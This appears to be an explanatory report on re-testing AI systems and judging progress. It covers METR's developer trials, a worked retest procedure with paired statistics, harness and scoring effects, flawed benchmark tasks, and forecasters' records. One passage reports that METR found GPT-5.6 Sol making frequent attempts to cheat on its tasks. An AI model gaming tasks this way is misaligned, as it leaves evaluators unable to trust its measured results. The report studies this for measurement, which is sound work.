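The note changed at least one other person's view. Rosendahl (2026), in *From the president*, a column for users of Knuth's typesetting program TeX, admits he had no idea a language model could reason like this until he read it. He also reports that Knuth added descriptions of similar work with other models, and ended the latest revision by asking people to leave him in peace to finish his books.

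### Programmers who felt faster than they were

Exams test what a model can do alone, but METR tested whether AI saved experienced programmers time and compared the results with what the programmers believed. In its first trial, published in July 2025, 16 developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects (software whose code is public). METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long it took.

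METR (2026) reports that, in data from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, with a confidence interval (a range of plausible values) from 2% to 39% longer. On average, the developers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, so they must have believed it was saving them roughly a fifth of their time.

Feeling more productive is therefore poor evidence of progress unless people also time their work. This weakens the programmers' accounts of a leap in November 2025, which were nearly all reports of the writers' own experience. The trial does not show that those accounts were wrong, since the tools had changed by then.

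METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took an estimated 18% less time for the original developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and the original developers' interval overlaps slightly with the one from the first trial.

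The apparent reversal from 19% slower to 18% faster is therefore uncertain. METR also considers the new data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made refusals more common. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One developer reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand.

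Suppose, for example, that a developer has nine four-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, and one task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together they take 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Some developers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed depending on whether they could use AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than its estimates show, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much more. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says more strongly that the new data suggest a "material acceleration", but the more cautious wording fits the intervals better.

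METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking how much AI increased the value of their work (METR, 2026). The median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The wording was the same for each date, but everyone gave all three answers in one sitting, so the answers reflect what people remembered and expected rather than measurements repeated over time.

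The figure for March 2025 is hard to reconcile with the first trial, in which a different group of developers was slower with AI during the same months. Value differs from speed, but METR expects estimates of speed to be higher, which makes the disagreement worse. METR's employees gave lower answers than any other group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made them more accurate, or they may have given it too much weight. METR would like to survey the same people again, which would show whether the forecast of 2.5 matches what they report in 2027.

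### How far to trust these records

In each of these comparisons, something other than the model changed as well.

| Test | Earlier and later result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan's midterm | 31, then 73 out of 100 | The person who ran it |
| Landsburg's exam | 0, then 4 out of 90 | The person who ran it |
| Davis's problems | Much better, with gaps | Tools (GPT-4 had two plug-ins) |
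| Maryland law exams, 2025 and 2026 | Little difference | Exams, students and reasoning setting |
| METR's trials (original developers) | 19% slower, then 18% faster, with wide error bars | Pay, and which developers and tasks took part |

The changes in the first two rows are trivial, and those in the last are serious enough to put the whole comparison in doubt.

A larger problem is that people are more likely to publish surprising results. Caplan and Knuth both wrote because a result had astonished them. Someone who tries a new chatbot on an old question and gets the same wrong answer usually has nothing to write about. Suppose 100 people repeat a test and 20 of them see a dramatic change. If half of those 20 publish, and only one in twenty of the others does, readers will find ten reports of dramatic change and four without it. They will think that about 70% of re-tests show a dramatic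 change, when the true figure is 20%. The real proportions are unknown, and selection can also make change look smaller, as it did when the keenest AI users stayed out of METR's trial.

Most of the exam results also come from a single run, and Barnett's marks show how much individual answers can vary. Landsburg's readers reran several of his questions on GPT-4 and got different answers, though Landsburg still gave nearly all of them zero.

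Caplan, Barnett and Landsburg all knew that they were marking a machine's answers. After the 2025 round, the Maryland professors planned to avoid this by having the registrar paste a model's answers into the usual exam software, with a few deliberate spelling mistakes, so that they could grade "truly blindly". Markers who know the source don't always favour their own side, however. Caplan stood to lose $500 if AI did well on his exams, yet he gave GPT-4 seven more marks than Barnett, who stood to win. This makes their agreement on an A more convincing.

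Despite these weaknesses, Caplan's well-documented midterm is enough to show that an answer can change within months. Landsburg's exam shows that the same upgrade can make almost no difference to a different test in the same subject. But a handful of records that became public mostly because they were surprising cannot show how often a re-test changes the answer, or how large the typical change is.

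To estimate that, testers would have to decide in advance to publish whatever they find. The Maryland professors come closest, since they intend to repeat their exams in future semesters and have published a round in which little changed. Caplan's bet should provide another result of this kind by January 2029, unless he concedes first.

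## Building a test and running it again

A private test can avoid most of the weaknesses in these published comparisons, because the tester can choose the tasks, the marking rules and the test dates before seeing any answers. Suppose a housing advice office wants to know whether AI can answer tenants' questions about their leases, and whether it is improving. The office and its results are invented, but the procedure would suit most work that produces an answer someone can check.

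### Choosing the tasks

The office takes 40 questions from closed case files and removes the names. Some questions are easy, such as what day the rent is due. Others require an adviser to combine three clauses with a later amendment. This range matters because a test can fail to show progress if it is too hard, as Landsburg's exam was in 2023, or too easy, as Maryland's law exams have probably become.

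A test of 30 to 50 tasks is a compromise between sensitivity and marking time. Ten tasks would reveal only a very large change, and 200 would take so long to mark that few people would agree to do it a second time. Marking 40 answers at five minutes each takes one person three hours and 20 minutes.

Tasks that AI has already failed belong in the set, including the lease that a chatbot once misread. But the series of results starts with the first full round, not with those old failures. Answers vary from run to run, so when a task is chosen because a model failed it once, the same model will sometimes pass it the next time.

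Each question must be answerable from the documents the system receives. The office can check this by giving the question and documents to a colleague who doesn't know the case. It has to remove the adviser's original reply from the file, since the reply contains the answer. About half of the yes-or-no questions should have "no" as the right answer. The office also keeps the test set off the web and uses an account whose provider does not train models on customers' conversations.

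### Settling the rules before the first answer

An answer passes if an adviser could send it to the tenant after changing no more than the wording. It must reach the right conclusion, cite the right clause and invent nothing. The office writes this standard down with two or three examples of passing and failing answers.

The rule also has to cover partly right answers. Davis (2025), in *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, gave o3 between 68% and 78% in mathematics, depending on how much credit two of its answers deserved. A ten-point range could easily hide or create a difference between two models. The office gives no partial credit, but it labels a failure a near-miss if one small correction would have made it a pass.

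Before the first run, the office also writes down how many passes it expects, say 10 out of 40. Otherwise, staff could easily believe afterwards that the result was obvious.

How many times to run each task depends on how much the answers vary. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3.5 the same survey questions twice each. Between the two runs, 2.8% of answers changed for the March 2023 version and 7.0% for the June version. At those rates, one to three of the office's 40 answers would change even if the model stayed the same. *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark of research questions, runs each question three times and uses the majority result. An office without time for that can at least run ten tasks twice to see how much its own results vary.

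The markers should not know which system wrote an answer. A colleague other than the markers copies all the answers into one plain format, numbers them and shuffles them. Two people mark each answer separately before they discuss it. In later rounds, the markers mark the old answers again, mixed in with the new ones, so that they judge both by the same standard on the same day. The office must therefore keep the complete answers as well as the marks.

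### What to write down each time

Gringras and Salahshoor's proposed reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, is just as useful for logging a private test. It has 13 items in four blocks.

| Items | What they cover | The office's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Exact model name, provider and means of access, dates of the test | Name copied from the settings page; paid web app; 11–13 May 2026 |
| 4–6 | Tier and reason for choosing it, what the result is meant to represent, what it is compared with | Mid-range model; "the tool our advisers have"; no comparison yet |
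| 7–11 | Reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, surrounding software, prompt | Reasoning on, standard effort; full lease attached, no web search; no other software; prompt saved |
| 12–13 | Randomness settings and number of runs, whether the conclusion stays within the evidence | App's default settings; one run; "applies to our 40 questions" |

According to Gringras and Salahshoor, a published paper should state at least the exact model name, whether reasoning was on, and what the result is meant to represent (the best AI available, for instance, or only a cheap tier). They estimate that this takes about two sentences. The fuller specification of the checklist sets a different minimum, the model name and the date, and they have not yet reconciled the two.

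Each test result needs a date as well as a model name, because the model can change while its name stays the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one such case. Researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name in OpenAI's API (which lets other software use the model). In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

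### Comparing two rounds

In May the office's system passes 14 of the 40 tasks, or 35%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval is wide, about 22% to 50% by the Wilson method, a standard formula that *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) also uses. In November a newer model passes 22, or 55%, with an interval of about 40% to 69%. The two intervals overlap, so the office might conclude that it has learned nothing.

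That would waste the most useful feature of the test, which is that both rounds used the same tasks.

| | Passed in November | Failed in November |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in May | 12 | 2 |
| Failed in May | 10 | 16 |

Ten tasks went from fail to pass between the rounds, and two went from pass to fail. If the office ignored this and treated the rounds as separate samples of 40 tasks, the usual test for comparing two percentages would give a p-value of about 0.07, or about 0.12 in its exact version. Both are above the customary cut-off of 0.05, so by that standard the improvement could be luck.

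McNemar's test uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the two models were equally good, each of those 12 tasks would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a coin. Twelve tosses can fall in 4,096 ways, and in 1 + 12 + 66 = 79 of them there are two losses or fewer. A result this lopsided in either direction therefore has a probability of

p = 2 × 79 / 4,096 ≈ 0.04

The 28 unchanged tasks drop out because they contain no information about which model is better.

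Reusing the same questions removes one source of luck. A different set in November might have been easier, and the calculation would have to allow for that. The estimated gain is 20 percentage points either way, but reusing the questions narrows the approximate 95% interval from between −1 and 41 points to between 4 and 36. To get the same precision with new questions, the office would need about 73 in each round.

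*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that pairing helps only if the two models tend to find the same tasks hard. If their results had been unrelated, the same totals of 14 and 22 would typically have come from about 14 gains and 6 losses, and p would have been 0.12. Pairing would then have been neither better nor worse than comparing the totals.

Nobody needs to repeat the arithmetic. The following table gives the smallest number of gains that brings p below 0.05.

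| Tasks lost | Gains needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 13 |

The office's result is only just statistically significant. With nine gains instead of ten, p would be about 0.07, so one disputed mark could make the result non-significant. It is better to describe it as fairly good evidence of an improvement of uncertain size than to call it "significant".

The opposite mistake, missing a real change, is probably more common. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) warns that small test sets can detect only large improvements. Suppose a new model really gains 25% of tasks like these and loses 5%. A test of 40 tasks would give p below 0.05 only a little more than half the time. If the model gained 35% and lost 5%, that would rise to about six times in seven. A round with no clear change is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed.

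These figures don't measure how well AI handles leases in general. Davis points out that his problems were neither a random nor a representative sample of any kind of mathematics, and the office's hand-picked questions have the same limitation. The paired test can show that one system did better than another on this set, but the advisers have to judge whether the set resembles next year's cases.

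### When to run it again

The main schedule should be fixed in advance, for example every May and November. People who test only when the news is exciting will mostly test after impressive launches and have no results from the quiet periods in between.

For a set of 40 tasks, six months is about the shortest useful interval between tests. The ECI rises by about 7 points in that time. Under the index's formula, that would raise the pass rate on tasks a model passes half the time to about 64% if they were graded like WeirdML, and about 81% if they were graded like ARC-AGI. With 40 tasks, you would often miss the first change and usually detect the second. Researchers who grade automatically can test far more often. *ChatLog* (2023) put the same questions to ChatGPT every month, and some every day.

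A major release justifies an extra round of testing, preferably a week or two after launch. Tests of GPT-5 on its first day might have been skewed by a fault in the switch that chose which model answered. But the model at the top of the index changes about every seven weeks, and testing each new leader would add work and false alarms. With seven comparisons a year, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be up to 30%.

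Near-misses are worth retrying sooner. If an answer was right except for the date on which notice expires, a slightly better model may fix that error and make the task usable. The office can rerun these few tasks every month or two, but it must keep the results out of the main series, because rerunning only failures can show only gains, even if the model has not changed.

### When behaviour changes and capability may not

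The best-known repeated test of a chatbot seemed to show a sharp drop in accuracy. In the first version of their study, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

However, all 500 numbers were prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers (products of smaller numbers) in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". A model that switches from always answering yes to always answering no will fall from 100% to zero on a test where the answer is always yes, even though it could not tell primes from composites at either time. The office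 therefore also needs questions whose right answer is no.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a model's capabilities from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. They argued that a company's later adjustments to a model often change its behaviour, while its capabilities come from the long initial training and stay much the same. That distinction was clearer in 2023 than it is now, because companies now rely on later training to improve skills such as coding.

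Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version must have been doing better than guessing on this set. The two findings probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with a factor below 30, which excluded even numbers and other easy cases. The June version had also stopped working through the problem, although the prompt told it to think step by step. The average answer shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. Without the step-by-step instruction, the March version scored 59.6%, so much of the fall came from a change in how the model responded to this instruction. Neither test shows whether a different prompt would have restored the old accuracy.

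The same study's coding test could be read as either a decline or an improvement. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the testing site could not process. After the researchers removed the extra text, the share that passed rose from 52% to 70% over the same period. Formatting can also exaggerate progress. When GPT-4 answered questions through software that searched Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version had often ignored the format the software needed. In at least one case, it did so after finding the right answer.

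The office should therefore note why each answer failed, such as a wrong conclusion, a refusal or an unusable format. It can then count the answers that are right in substance and, separately, those an adviser can use as they stand. The second count still matters. AI as Normal Technology concedes that frustrated users whose old prompts no longer work take little comfort in knowing that the capability still exists.

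Total scores can also hide how many answers have changed. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about four points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. An adviser who had learned which questions to trust it with would need to learn again, and would find that out only from a task-by-task record.

### When the surrounding software changes

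ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, scored by how few actions a system needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, in results published the same day. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long.

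Someone who saw Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% as two rounds of one test would report a 37-point leap by a model that had not changed. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a similar mistake that did spread, in which people compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard harness. TNW had made this comparison in its own launch coverage. In the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain, but one of 55 points instead of 92.

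The effect of one setting can also depend on another. In the standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its score from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the other harness, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, including off. If a log recorded the reasoning setting but not the harness, a reader couldn't make sense of these results.

Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its own products. The company benefits from the higher score, but that score is also more useful to customers who want to know what those products can do. ARC Prize keeps the minimal harness to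 test every company's model the same way, and now reports both results.

Either choice is sound for a repeated test if it stays the same, but the office cannot freeze a web app. If the app gains a document search between May and November, the office should describe the improvement as a change in the product, and run the tasks with the search turned off if the app allows it. Such features can make a difference, but their effect is hard to assess on a small set of tasks. Davis found that o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 65% without web search and about 83% with it. When the parts of his problems are counted separately, the model did better with search on four parts and worse on one. The exact paired test gives p of about 0.38 for that result, and Davis rightly called the sample too small for a confident conclusion.

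### Faulty tasks and leaked answers

The 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified came from real repairs to public software, and engineers had already checked them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct solutions.

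Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover the 362 that o3 usually solved. A perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might therefore score only about 84%. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which may have been because it was nearing that limit, though it looked like progress was slowing.

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions, evidently from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Faulty tasks lower a score and leaked tasks raise it, so readers can't tell from the score alone how large either effect is.

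The replacement benchmark was also flawed. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test on which the best models improved from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too weak, so incomplete repairs could pass. Five engineers in the audit judged each suspicious task independently before seeing the automated analysis, a precaution that the office's markers can copy.

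The office should check both the failures and a sample of the passes for faulty questions. If it checked only the failures, it would remove unfair failures but keep undeserved passes, so the score would rise without any improvement in the model. The office has to remove a faulty question from every round. Suppose two of the 16 questions that failed both times are missing a page of the lease. Without them, the results are 14 of 38 (37%) and 22 of 38 (58%). The paired result doesn't change, because those two questions never counted in it.

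Private case files are much less likely to leak than public code, but the office sends them to the provider in every round. It can roughly check for leaks by adding a few new questions from recent cases each year. If the system does much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones may have leaked.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

METR (2026) obtained three different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs, depending on how it scored the model's frequent attempts to cheat. Counting those attempts as failures, as METR usually does, gave about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but the interval was 13 to 11,400 hours because several of the long tasks had no data left. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

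The earlier Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Depending on the rule, a journalist could have reported that Sol was worse than Mythos Preview or many times better. METR had a rule in place before it saw the result, so it at least had a default that it couldn't have chosen to suit the outcome.

The office faces a smaller version of this problem when an answer reaches the right conclusion by citing a clause that doesn't exist. Under its written rule, that answer fails. Eventually there will be an answer the rule doesn't cover, such as one that is right but tells the tenant to see a solicitor. The office then extends the rule and marks the old answers again, which it can do only because it kept them.

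The saved answers can also be used to check whether the marking has changed. Suppose that in November the markers, working blind, pass two May answers they originally failed, and the newer model also passed both tasks. The May score becomes 16, which means a quarter of the apparent improvement came from more generous marking. The gains drop from ten to eight, and p rises from 0.04 to 0.11.

### The tool people have and the best one available

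Testing the system the office's advisers already use is more useful for deciding what they should hand over to AI this month, while testing the best system on the market is more useful for judging what AI can do. A test of 40 tasks is small enough for the office to run on both.

| Tasks passed out of 40 | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| The office's own tool | 14 | 22 |
| The best system it could buy | 21 | 30 |

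In November the office's own tool fails 18 tasks. The best system passes nine of those but fails one that the office's tool passes, so it fails ten in total. The difference between the two is unlikely to be luck (p of about 0.02). The difference of eight tasks is a gap in access, which the office could close by paying for the better system. The ten tasks that the best system fails are a gap in capability, at least with the set-up the office tried, and the office can't close that gap today by spending more.

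An adviser who saw only the first row might say that AI cannot do 18 of these tasks, when a better product could already do half of them. A manager who saw only the second row might assume that staff have a tool that passes 30 tasks, when theirs passes 22.

The best system has to be tested with reasoning on, the full documents and a carefully written prompt. The best system will change from round to round, so the office should use the same rule to choose it each time. For instance, it might always test whichever model has the highest ECI score among those the public can buy. This is the purpose of the checklist item on what a result is meant to represent.

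If the provider still offers the May version in November, running it again gives a useful control. If it again passes about 14 tasks, the rise to 22 very probably comes from the newer model. If it now passes 18, something else has changed, perhaps the app, the prompt or the marking. Providers eventually retire old versions, so this check may be possible for only a few months.

### Adding harder tasks

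A set of tasks stops being useful well before a system passes all of them. Once a system passes 32 of 40 tasks, a later system can gain at most eight, and eight gains with two losses are not enough to bring p below 0.05. The best system, with 30 passes, is already close to that point. METR had a similar problem. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, so METR's measurements became unstable just as the best models reached that length.

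The office should therefore write harder questions in November, while the old ones still show differences. It adds 15 and gives them to both of its systems in the same week as the original 40. Testing the same systems on both sets links the sets, just as the ECI links benchmarks through models tested on several of them. Fifteen questions are too few for the ECI's kind of calculation, but the office can see how much harder they are than the original 40 for these two systems.

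The two sets need separate scores. Suppose that next May the best system passes 33 of the original questions and 5 of the new ones. The combined score would be 38 of 55, or 69%, which looks like a fall from November's 75% even though the score on the original set rose from 30 to 33. Reporting the sets separately shows that rise and gives the new set its own starting point in November.

The office should keep the easy questions for as long as it has time to mark them, because they show when an update has broken something that used to work. If the marking becomes too much, the office can set aside any question that both systems have passed three rounds in a row and ask it again once a year. Paired comparisons then use only the questions asked in both rounds.

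## How forecasters of AI progress have done

Several groups have published dated forecasts of AI progress that anyone can now check against the results. Many of these forecasters follow AI closely or have a good record on other subjects, so they should judge its pace better than someone who relies on one old trial. Even so, they have mostly underestimated progress on tests of capability. Some forecasts overestimated progress, including a few by people who expected it to be very fast.

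### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) or experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and nuclear war. They made their forecasts between June and October, shortly before ChatGPT came out. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions.

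| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI did better than participants expected on all four results in the table, largely for the same reason: language models improved quickly. Someone who gave such rapid improvement a 10% chance would have put low probabilities on all four outcomes and been wrong four times because of one development. The tournament is therefore good evidence that participants underestimated AI between 2022 and 2025, but weaker evidence that they always do.

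An earlier contest had a similar result. Between 2021 and 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores, again including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, superforecasters by more. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the most accurate. The contest overlaps with the tournament in period and subject, so it adds less evidence than a test without that overlap would.

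The tournament's participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain their errors about AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

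The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, so their forecasts missed by less on AI but by more on climate. Their smaller errors on AI may therefore partly reflect enthusiasm for their own subject as well as knowledge of it. Across all short-run questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants with two mechanical baseline forecasts. One assumed that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat either. Many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both baselines. On the AI benchmarks, however, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

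Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than assuming the existing trend would continue. Participants still did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

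### A panel that answers every month

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public new questions about AI roughly every month. In the survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. OpenAI had released the model nine days before the deadline.

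The 2030 forecast therefore came true about five years early, but on very few problems. A reader commented on the post that the set contained 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the median expert had expected about two. The four best earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already do. The 95% interval for five out of 15, by the method the housing office used, runs from about 15% to 58%. The experts' forecast was too low, but 15 problems are too few to tell by how much.

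The panel's forecasts of time horizons are more informative. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, participants predicted the longest task that a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In under three weeks, the record had risen by most of what the median expert and superforecaster expected for the year, although a single measurement has wide error bars and does not prove the forecasts wrong.

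The experts' median prediction for when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours was 2030. Growth from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months, at the slow end of the published estimates, while growth from there to eight hours in 2030 implies a doubling roughly every three years. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believed both. Together, they suggest that experts expected the trend to continue for a few months and then slow sharply, like the forecasters who damped rising sales figures.

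Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, two years before the experts did. In 2022 they had been the more sceptical group about AI.

### A year that forecasters got about right

Forecasters do not always underestimate benchmark scores. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most respondents came through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

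| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a strong human solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
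| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The high one, for SWE-bench Verified, may have missed because faulty questions held down scores. Epoch AI doubted this, but OpenAI's later audit suggests that even a perfect programmer might have scored only about 84%.

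These forecasters differed from the tournament's in two ways. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were inclined to predict fast progress. Many also had recent evidence that made a FrontierMath score of 40% much easier to predict. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and it raised the best score from 2% to 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after that announcement.

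Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave the companies' combined revenue rate as $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024 the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure supplied. The same multiple of the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue grew 4.8 times over the following year.

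People who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later were about equally accurate. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. A person's long-run view is therefore a poor guide to how they will forecast next year's scores. Similarly, participants' accuracy on short-run questions in the tournament had no clear relation to their views on long-run risks.

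### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI takes over the work of improving AI and becomes superhuman within about three years. In February 2026, two of its writers compared its predictions for 2025 with the outcomes in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, at which a change that takes a year in the scenario would take about eighteen months. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on schedule, however. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, based on preliminary data.

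They graded their own predictions, but they did not choose the most flattering method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% in February, and using the median would have given 84%. Also, a 65% pace counts as a failure only relative to a very fast scenario. A forecaster who had expected a third of that progress would have been further from the truth.

Some of their colleagues made the same kind of error in the 2025 survey. Jonas Vollmer of the AI Futures Project finished 10th out of 413. His weakest question relative to other participants was SWE-bench Verified, where his forecast was too high.

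The researcher Ajeya Cotra has forecast AI progress as both too slow and too fast. In 2020 she published a model that estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need and when companies would have it, which pointed to the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers most of the model's premises right but its conclusion about twenty years too late, judged against what informed people now expect, since the outcome isn't yet known. By December 2024 she was slightly overestimating progress in capability. She reported on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecasts in the 2025 survey were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she had forecast a week before o3 was announced. She came third overall, although, like the median forecaster, she badly underestimated revenue.

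In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider range of people on their forecasts for the previous eighteen months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts and his own March 2025 forecasts also underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and in his view only by a little. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to eighteen months. Some of it therefore took three times as long as promised, which anyone who planned around those dates might not consider a small error.

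The accuracy of a forecast may depend as much on its subject as on who makes it. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people with good records of forecasting AI earned them on technical questions, and that politics, the economy and culture are much harder to predict. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Most of its technical forecasts held up, including that chatbots would develop into agents, but most of its political and cultural ones did not. The 2025 survey fits this pattern, since its forecasts were good for benchmarks but poor for revenue and public concern.

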